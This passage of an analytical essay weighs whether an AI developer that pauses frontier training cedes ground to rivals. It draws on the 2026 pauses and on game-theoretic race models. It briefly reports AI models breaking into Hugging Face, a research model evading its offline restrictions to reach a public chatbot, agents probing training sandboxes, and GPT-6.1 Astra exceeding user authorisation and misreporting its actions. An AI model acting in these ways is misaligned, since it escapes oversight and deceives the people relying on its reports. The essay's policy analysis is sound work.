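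A three-point difference has no fixed value in months, so it doesn't mean China is one month behind. The scale also keeps changing. Fable 5's score fell from 60 to 50 when Artificial Analysis moved to a harder edition of its index in September, so subtracting one month's score from another's can be meaningless. The company warns that the index may not suit every use. The index combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and it wasn't designed to measure how close a model is to causing a catastrophe.

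It would be unwise to judge the ceding argument by just one of these numbers. Reasonable working figures are three months for the nearest American rival, seven months for a Chinese developer that can still copy other American companies, and 12 months for one that can't.

### What a pause of a given length costs

The table subtracts the length of a complete halt from each of those leads, assuming that followers keep their usual speed and that the paused developer doesn't catch up afterwards.

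| Length of halt | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 2.6 months left | 6.6 months left | 11.6 months left |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 months left | 5.6 months left | 10.6 months left |
| 6 months | overtaken after 3 months | 1 month left | 6 months left |
| 1 year | overtaken after 3 months | overtaken after 7 months | level at the end |

A six-week stop uses up almost half of a three-month lead, so Amodei has a point about the sacrifice. If today's leader alone took the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter asked for, it would lose first place to another American company, but probably not to a Chinese one.

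A company rarely halts everything, though, and a partial slowdown may reduce its lead only slightly. If sixteen times the computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. A developer that gave up half its computing power would therefore lose about three months of lead. This assumes that the past relationship between computing power and capability continues to hold.

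### First place, revenue and influence

A developer that pauses can lose its rank, its customers or its influence over how others handle safety, but it won't necessarily lose all three.

First place changes hands quickly. In early September, Google's best model was tenth on the Intelligence Index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). A few weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* had put Google's chances of reaching the state of the art again at zero. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* places it third on the index, with 61 points, and first on a separate index for coding agents. The 61 comes from a newer edition of the index, so it doesn't mean that Neon beat Fable 5, which scored 60 in June. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* adds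 that Artificial Analysis considered Neon a small improvement over Google's previous model, Carbon.

Google's recovery is evidence that a company can fall well behind and catch up within a few months, although Google had not paused. But Google has its own chips and an enormous advertising business to pay for the attempt. A company that depends on selling its latest model might not recover as easily.

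Revenue follows rank only loosely. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026) reported that 65.1% of the spending there in July went to Anthropic, whose share had exceeded 60% in every month since December. Those months include the whole period when Anthropic kept its strongest model, Mythos, from the public, and the temporary suspension of Fable 5.

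By the end of November, Google had overtaken Anthropic on OpenRouter, a similar service. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) explains that Google's 51.5% share counts only spending on the two companies' models, and EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that it covers only one platform. Even so, Google's share had roughly doubled in a month, from about a quarter. Among large businesses, Anthropic was far ahead. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic took 55% of their spending on access to AI models, and Google 9%.

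OpenRouter lets developers compare and switch models easily, so its users probably react to a new release sooner than the rest of the market. Price also affects their choices, and Neon costs 25% less than Claude Opus 5.5. A company that delays a release by pausing could lose these customers within weeks, while big companies with contracts and working software would take longer to leave.

A careful developer should worry most about losing influence, which is also the hardest loss to measure. Amodei believes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but he adds in a footnote that it also works to some extent for others. If so, a developer that drops from first to second loses only some of its influence. Its safety researchers would also still have nearly the best models to study. If it stopped for a few years, they would no longer have such models, and job applicants and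 customers would have less reason to care what the company thought.

### The pauses of 2026

The longest delay of the year held back a release rather than training. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public between February and June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His estimate is plausible, given how close OpenAI was by July. But Anthropic kept its share of spending on Vercel, so in this case it gave up rank without an obvious loss of revenue.

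OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. It stopped reinforcement learning for models OpenAI meant to release, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

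OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Artificial Analysis ranked it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in first place, with 53 points each on the harder index. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, released the same week, scored 48. OpenAI had been a point behind Anthropic in July, so it was, if anything, better placed after its pause than before. But this is weak evidence of how much ground the two-week pause gave up, because Astra must have been nearly finished by then and no rival could have trained a new frontier model in a fortnight. Any loss would show up in later models.

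The September pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to train offline got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

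During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set AI agents to break out of its training environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that frontier training now runs without internet access until the company considers its safeguards adequate. That restriction may set OpenAI back more than the pause did, since it has no fixed end. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks its rivals had no public confirmation that the pause was over.

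GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that had escaped. OpenAI had planned to release Astra in October, but Rai (2026) reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, that the company had dropped the plan. In tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done.

Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. Customers therefore got their upgrade two and a half to seven weeks later than planned. Meanwhile, Google released several Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

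OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. If both figures are right, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, was already slightly ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model, and OpenAI did not lose rank on that test by shelving the version between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. However, OpenAI chose which results to publish. It also claimed a record on a test of scientific work in a terminal, and the next day Google called Neon best in class on what appears to be the same test.

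The new model is also more capable in a way that matters for safety. According to the technology site InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is the first public model OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. Shelving a model for bad behaviour didn't stop the growth in capability for long.

Anthropic's delay comes closest to giving up future capability. The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed this was a precaution and that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic is using the time to move staff to safety work and make its model weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to recover some,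 but by no means all, of the lost time, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Google released Neon during this delay, but not because of it. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* noted in the summer that Google was already pretraining Gemini 4 and planned to release models almost monthly. The delay also can't explain Google's gains on OpenRouter, because even without the delay, a model due to start pretraining in November would not have been on sale that month. The hold on releases might have had some effect, though Fable 5.2 had come out only three weeks before.

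As of 4 December the delay is still running, so nobody can say what position it will leave Anthropic in. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. That is fair, but the same article notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. The shares rose about 7% when Amodei's essay appeared, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors thought the delay would not hurt the company.

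### From weeks to years

In these cases, short pauses seem to give up little ground, but there are several reasons not to estimate the ground lost in a long stop by multiplying that amount by 50.

Each company had finished or nearly finished models to sell while part of its work was paused, but a developer that stopped for two years would run out of them. Each also chose when to pause and what to exempt, presumably on terms it could tolerate. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within a few months of each other, which limited how much either lost to the other, and a company stopping alone wouldn't have that protection.

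Staff and investors can wait out a six-week stop without changing their plans. If they expected a stop to last, some would leave at once, and the developer could lose the people and computing power it needed to restart. In one forum scenario, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, Anthropic finds that it can't show its models are safe and loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day. The number is invented, but investors would probably react differently to a stop caused by bad news than to a planned delay.

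A month's lead may also matter more later. In Gan's scenario, AI systems speed up AI research so much that a developer spends about 15 months on the first half of the capability range and the last three on the second. A follower three months behind would be halfway along when the leader finished. Gaining or losing a lead that looks trivial now could therefore be decisive then.

### Pausing while computing power grows

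Losing ground would be worth it if a pause reduced the danger enough. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how this depends on timing. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. At that speed, he sets the chance of an irreversible loss of human control at 75%. This and the other main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements or Gan's own assumptions, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

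The model includes two kinds of risk. Running a system of a given capability carries some risk every month, which Gan calls state hazard. Building a more capable system carries a separate risk, called step hazard, which depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes.

Suppose first that nobody learns anything during a pause, and that the developer ends it with the same computing power it had at the start. The developer then resumes where it left off, and every later advance takes as long and is as risky as it would have been without the pause. The pause only adds time spent running the existing system, which carries some risk, so it makes catastrophe more likely.

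Now suppose computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. After a year's pause, the developer has four times as much. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so the developer initially moves twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without the pause. It therefore spends less time with the later, more dangerous systems, while its step hazard stays the same.

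Gan adds up the monthly hazards into a total, H, and calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability without a pause corresponds to an H of 1.386. Pausing for 12 months at the very start adds only 0.028 during the wait, because the first system is not very dangerous, and faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. H falls to 1.213 and the probability to about 70%, even though the calculation assumes that nobody learns anything.

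The later a pause starts, the more dangerous the system that exists during it. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause that starts at month 12.8 adds as much risk as it removes, and one that starts later raises the overall risk. The 12.8-month threshold depends on his inputs and applies only to a pause that produces no safety knowledge.

Gan's result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that state hazard rises with capability, because if every system were equally dangerous, the pause would only add months of exposure. The second is that advancing twice as fast doesn't make each step more dangerous. Critics of pauses often warn that it could, and call the unused computing power an overhang. Gan accepts that this effect could reverse his result.

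For a developer stopping alone, the most doubtful assumption is that its computing power keeps growing during the pause. Customers and investors pay for that growth, and they may not keep paying a company that has stopped. The result applies better to a short or industry-wide pause than to a long stop by one company.

If computing power grows, a developer can recover some of the ground it loses by pausing. In the scenario, a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start reaches the final level only about five months late. But it reaches the early levels almost a year late, and a rival could overtake it at those levels.

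Slowing down throughout is a poor substitute for an early pause if nobody learns anything. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power also uses up a year of lead, but in Gan's analysis it raises the risk by 5.4 points because the developer spends longer with every system, including the most dangerous ones.

Safety research makes much more difference than any of this. If the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety work during a 12-month pause that starts at month 1.5, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 20%. Most of the benefit of pausing therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

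### Whether the lead is long enough

The same model can be used to check whether a standard is out of reach in the time available. Suppose the standard limits the monthly chance of catastrophe to Gan's ceiling of about 1.6% for each of three companies. To meet it, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. At the productivity he assumes, that takes at least 17.2 months with every chip working on safety. The developer has 30 months in total, made up of the 18 months that development takes at full speed and a 12-month lead.

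That leaves no computing power for building the system. It also fails if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes. In that case, no plan can meet the ceiling without giving up more than a year.

Gan does find a plan that works at 69% of the assumed productivity. The developer works only on safety for a year, then repeats its original development path with an eighth of its growing computing power and puts the rest into safety. This reduces the risk to 8%. But customers get no service for 30 months, which no company could accept voluntarily while its rivals were still selling.

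A shorter lead makes the test harder to pass, even though the standard is the same. With a lead of three months instead of 12, the developer has 21 months in total, and safety research would have to be at least 82% as productive as Gan assumes. Gan also treats rivals only as a fixed deadline, so they neither speed up nor slow down when the leader stops.

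## Predicting how rivals respond to a stop

Rivals base their decisions partly on what the leader does. Like Gan, most people who make the ceding argument treat rivals' behavior as fixed, which amounts to setting s, the fall in rivals' risk that a stop causes, to zero.

### Carelessness as a response to competition

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, which is the chance that its system will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster is equally bad for everyone. Enmity is how much, if at all, teams dislike seeing a rival win safely.

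Suppose enmity is at its maximum, so each team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and all teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then can't choose a safety level greater than its lead without risking defeat. If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the lead is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.2, and the follower could beat it by cutting its own safety below 0.1. So the leader chooses 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster.

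If a third team with a capability of 0.7 joins, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to match, and the risk rises to 90%, even though the newcomer doesn't win. A third team with a capability of 0.2 would change nothing, because the leader only has to stay ahead of its closest competitor. If enmity were half as strong, the leader could maintain twice as much safety.

The same arithmetic applies when a team drops out. Suppose three teams are at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the leader stops. The team at 0.7 then leads by 0.4, and the risk falls from 90% to 60%. Ceding the frontier makes everyone safer in this case because the new leader has less reason to hurry. But if the third team were at 0.65, the new leader would be only 0.05 ahead and the risk would rise to 95%. The effect of a stop therefore depends on the gap between the second and third developers as well as the gap behind the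 leader. The top American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so if one of them stopped, the others would probably feel nearly as much pressure as before.

The model's assumptions favor stopping in one respect, since all its teams have the same character and any of them would be perfectly safe if nobody were chasing it. The ceding argument depends on less careful developers staying careless even with a comfortable lead. Both kinds of carelessness probably exist. A company that skips safety tests because it is behind might start running them once it leads, while one whose managers think the danger is imaginary would not. Anyone who predicts that a particular rival will be reckless should be able to say which kind of company it is.

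### Whether there is anything to win

Grace thinks the comparison with an arms race is misleading. In Time magazine in 2023, she pointed out that a country in an ordinary arms race can at least hope to win by getting ahead. In an AI race the winner may be the AI, in which case rushing could lead the country to lose.

"Let's think about slowing down AI", by Katja Grace, compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that, although sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, he can sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might go for it. The argument that a stop would cede AI to less careful developers follows the same reasoning. It is weak because the careful sprinter could also break the ice, and because he is acting on a guess about Bob, who may be making the same guess about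 him.

Grace doesn't claim that racing is always wrong. She writes that it depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one party's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. The answers can also differ between a company and the public. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the researchers and investors involved may care a great deal. A loss that a developer calls unacceptable might therefore do the public little harm.

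The thin-ice analogy works only if developers believe the ice is thin. In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, so slightly more than half gave a lower chance. In her essay on slowing down AI, Grace notes that the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because almost everyone can see that it does them no good. AI developers could coordinate in the same way if they agreed about the danger, but so far they don't agree.

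### When companies that want only profit would slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is its speed added up over time, so racing for two units of time adds two units of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company's capability exceeds the threshold. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters arrive, may grow as that company gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

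Until then, a company earns e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a company's own progress raises its earnings, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when both advance by the same amount.

In the paper's main example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2. The companies' profits multiply by about 2.7 in each unit of time if both race, and by about 1.6 if both move at the speed of the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

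Two cutoffs determine what happens. The lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is the rate of profit growth that the companies give up by pacing together, which is 0.5 in the example. Pacing makes sense for them only if it spares them a hazard at least that large. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival races regardless. Such a leader gives up more growth by slowing down, at a rate of 1.0 in the example, because its rival's progress keeps hurting it.

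Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with what they call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as attractive as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. They then look for equilibria, in which neither company could do better by changing only its own plan. The example gives these results.

| Effective hazard | Is it an equilibrium for both to race? | Is it an equilibrium for both to pace? |
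|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

These companies slow down only when the danger is high. With a constant hazard and a time unit of one year, a hazard of 0.5 would mean a 39% chance of disaster within the year, and 1.0 would mean 63%. Companies with slower-growing profits would give up less by pacing, so a smaller risk would be enough to slow them. Faster safety research would also lower the cutoffs, because it makes keeping to the threshold less costly. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

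### The cost of slowing down alone

The middle row of the table matters most for the ceding argument, because incentives alone don't determine what the companies will do there. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two companies will race if each expects the other to race. They could also pace if each expected the other to pace, and both would then be better off.

At this hazard, Fudenberg and Koh consider a developer with a slight lead. It starts exactly on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival starts at 0.10. The leader slows to the speed of the threshold while the rival races and catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival always races, it keeps racing from there, and the leader resumes racing without its lead. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along.

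So slowing down alone is a mistake here, as the ceding argument predicts, but it leaves the leader only 1.5% worse off than racing. If the rival instead starts pacing once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 by the paper's formulas, or 7% more than racing. A leader unsure which kind of rival it faced should therefore slow down if it saw at least a 17% chance that the rival would start pacing.

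That figure is not a general rule. A hazard of 0.9 is close to the upper cutoff, where a company that slows down alone loses nothing. At a hazard of 0.5 it would lose 7.5%, and nothing the rival did afterwards would make up for the loss. The example also assumes a short slowdown by a company that can race again as soon as it sees what its rival does, which a company that stopped for good could not do.

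In this model, the follower races until it draws level, whether or not it intends to pace afterwards. So a leader that slows down can't yet tell from its rival's sprint whether the rival is willing to hold back. A rival's rapid progress during a pause therefore doesn't show that restraint is futile, though people often cite it as proof. That progress is also harmless in the model, because only the most capable system poses a danger.

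The response also depends on how far above the threshold both companies start. They can pause until safety catches up if they are slightly above it, but if they are far above it they keep racing, because waiting would take too long and their existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. Rivals are therefore more likely to wait for a standard that is a year out of reach than for one that is ten years away.

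When both companies do better by pacing than by racing, each can also sustain pacing by threatening to race from then on if the other speeds up. The threat is believable as long as racing is an equilibrium. But a developer that has promised to stop regardless of what its rivals do can't make that threat.

### Hidden models

This kind of threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens when a company's newest model stays hidden until release, so its rival sees only what the company had some time ago.

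A company can then break an agreement to pace and race in secret until it releases its first faster-than-agreed model. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead that it will keep. A longer delay before models are released makes this lead bigger and cheating more tempting. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay. Between the cutoffs, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. At or above the upper cutoff, it lasts however long the delay, because racing isn't worth the danger even for a company that could do it unnoticed.

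If the hazard in the earlier example is constant above the threshold and the companies discount future profits at the paper's rate of 3, pacing survives a delay of up to 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. If a unit were a year, those limits would be about seven months and one month. American companies often keep new models internal for months, which could be enough to undermine an agreement when the risk is only moderately high.

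Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting outside evaluators track their internal progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had concluded nearly the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The results differ mostly because of timing. In the earlier model, teams choose a safety level once, so all they can do with information about a close rival is cut corners in advance. In the newer one, companies can watch each other and react, which is closer to the situation of real developers, who revise their plans every few months. It would still be sensible for an evaluator to confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed limit without publishing exactly how capable its models are.

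### What Fudenberg and Koh leave out

The danger in their model depends on how capable the leading system is, not on who built it. The model therefore leaves out the main worry behind the ceding argument, that the new leader would be more dangerous than the old one. It can help predict whether a rival would slow down, but not how bad it would be if the rival didn't.

Safety research in the model also proceeds at the same speed whatever the companies do, so a developer gains nothing by moving researchers from capability to safety during a pause, although this produced most of the benefit in Gan's scenario. The follower doesn't copy the leader, so it advances just as fast after the leader stops producing anything new. Both omissions make slowing down look less worthwhile than it probably is.

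A more serious problem is that both companies know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about this more than about almost anything else. A rival's behaviour depends on the risk it believes in, so if it thinks its models are well below the threshold, it will see no reason to slow down.

The companies care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the companies would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. More patient companies would also pace more readily. Those in the example are very impatient, since at a discount rate of 3 a dollar of profit one unit of time away is worth only about five cents today. But the example has only two companies, and an agreement among five or six would be harder to keep.

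### A moratorium between states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to the United States and China. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states directly and ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in the states' own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

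Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. A win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states, while a win by a pausing state carries no risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of experts. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so an advantage of 1 leaves the loser with nothing. The loss from a catastrophe is measured on the same scale and can be larger than 1. Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap between them, on who is racing, and on how uncertain the technology is.

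The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states, in each of the three settings that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | A joint pause can hold if a catastrophe costs more than | A state pauses even against a racing rival if a catastrophe costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

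Both states race when the cost is below the lower figure and pause when it is above the higher one. Between the two figures, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise. As with the two companies, the same incentives can lead to either outcome.

Uncertainty helps because cutting corners is less tempting when it may not bring victory. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Leonard Dung, who co-wrote the paper, had already questioned with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), whether winning would give a state a decisive advantage. If they are right, racing is less attractive than politicians tend to assume. But predicting how rivals will respond depends on what politicians believe, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

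When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is 0.1, and the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader will pause even against a racing rival if it rates the harm from a catastrophe above about 1, while the follower will keep racing unless it rates that harm above about 3.7. If the leader pauses alone, its chance of winning falls from 90% to 67%, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 15% to 5% because only the follower's system is dangerous.

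That result is a weaker reply to the ceding argument than it looks, because the pausing state here can still win. It is still building superintelligence, but more slowly and perfectly safely. Nobody can do that when the standard is unattainable, so the result applies to a developer that has a safe but slow method. A state that stopped building would have no chance of winning, and the rival's full 15% risk would remain.

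The New Indian Express describes Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as a Subversion document, because the essay assumes that China won't stop and relies on chip controls to keep it behind. The newspaper objects that a follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that taking away its chips doesn't make it more afraid. That is true in the model, but chip controls could still reduce the danger. If they raised the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 99%, the follower would still race, and the chance of a catastrophe after a lone pause would fall from 5% to less than 1%.

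Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as more damaging. They cite the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, the international AI safety summits and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This evidence is rather weak, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and a government can set up a safety institute without being any closer to a pause. Roussel and colleagues also concede that a ruling party facing an election may not act in the country's long-term interest, and that a moratorium would probably be harder to sustain with more than two competing states.

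### How people behave in a race game

The pauses of 2026 do little to test these predictions, because they were too short or too recent for a rival to have changed its training plans in response. An experiment can at least show how people react to each other in a simplified race.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had earlier tested on people. Two players run competing AI companies. In each round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half steps and earns more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 points, and tied players share it.

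The winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it always chose Unsafe, the chance of a setback is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. If it chose Unsafe less often, the chance is proportionally lower. The loser keeps its small earnings and faces no such risk.

Over a typical race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can each expect about 59 points. In the 60% version, two who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 27. But if one player always chooses Safe, the other has an incentive to cheat, because choosing Unsafe just once can take the whole prize at a risk of about 7%.

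People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. They were more likely to choose it if they were behind or if their rival had just chosen it, and the rival's last move was by far the best predictor of their next one. The size of the risk mattered less than it should have, with no clear difference between the 60% and 90% versions.

These patterns are mildly encouraging for a developer thinking of slowing down. Its rival would see a safe move and be ahead, and people tended to play more safely in each of those situations. In the ceding argument, the rival is careless throughout, but the people in this experiment mostly weren't. However, winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, so the more careful player did tend to lose.

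The analyses of what people responded to were exploratory. They show associations, but don't establish that one player's restraint caused the other's. The setback in the game also affects only the winner. In a real catastrophe the loser would suffer too, which should make people more cautious about racing and more worried about a reckless rival. And choosing Safe still moves a player forward, so nobody in the experiment ever stopped.

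The language models behaved less like people than their averages might suggest. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People used many different strategies, but most of the models kept to one or two. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Instructing a model to adopt a very bold personality instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

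Some of the models may not have followed the game at all. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues warn against treating such play as informed strategy. Their warning matters for anyone using language models to predict what companies will do in an AI race, because the result could depend mostly on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions.

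Races with three to five players didn't settle whether extra competitors make a race less safe. GPT-5-nano's rate of Unsafe choices rose from 16% with three players to 27% with four, then fell to 22% with five. The payoffs changed with the number of players, so these figures can't test the prediction of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

### The race to the top

In all these models, rivals respond to a developer's speed. Amodei's race to the top describes a different response, in which rivals copy how a developer works. If he is right, a careful developer makes the others safer by staying in the race and would lose some of that influence by stopping. In the break-even formula, this loss reduces s and could make it negative.

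Amodei describes several ways this happens. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. Responsible practices attract talented people, and competitors copy those practices to avoid losing those people. Detailed public accounts of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

Amodei's best example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect.

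The mechanism is believable, partly because rivals only have to want the same employees, not be virtuous. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that it can lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about a practice, because people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit in there and may praise the practice for that reason.

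A better-documented case came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, whether or not anyone else did. Sam Altman, chief executive of its main rival, OpenAI, soon announced that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This is the response that the race to the top predicts.

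Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so OpenAI had its own reasons to invite inspectors in. Neither company has fully kept the promise. Mowshowitz reported in December that evaluators were getting in and doing useful work, but without an employee's full access, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property and find the arrangement expensive and annoying.

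Letting evaluators in also hurts a company much less than stopping would, because it can go on training at full speed. A rival that copied a stop would risk losing customers and its place in the race, which would matter far more to it than disappointing a few job candidates. Amodei seems to have seen the difference. In September he committed Anthropic alone to letting evaluators in, but said that slowing down would need coordination across the industry and then between governments. Anthropic has since unilaterally delayed a training run, and as of 4 December it is too early to know whether anyone will follow.

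Mowshowitz's main objection is that when Anthropic builds frontier systems to influence safety practices, it pushes its rivals to build more capable systems as well as to copy its precautions. He thinks even Anthropic's precautions are badly inadequate, so he considers this a bad tradeoff. Someone who thought the precautions were nearly good enough could reasonably accept the tradeoff.

Nobody has measured either effect, so it is hard to say which is larger. But Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field and that a company behind the leader keeps some influence, and together these concessions weaken the case for leading. A developer that stayed a little behind could also pause for a few weeks or months without falling so far back that rivals stopped paying attention to it.

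## Choosing the form of a commitment to stop

A developer can wait to decide until a pause looks necessary, or it can promise beforehand what it will do. An early promise gives rivals and governments something to plan around, and makes it harder for the developer to talk itself out of stopping once stopping has become expensive. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is only one form of such a commitment.

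### Four kinds of promise

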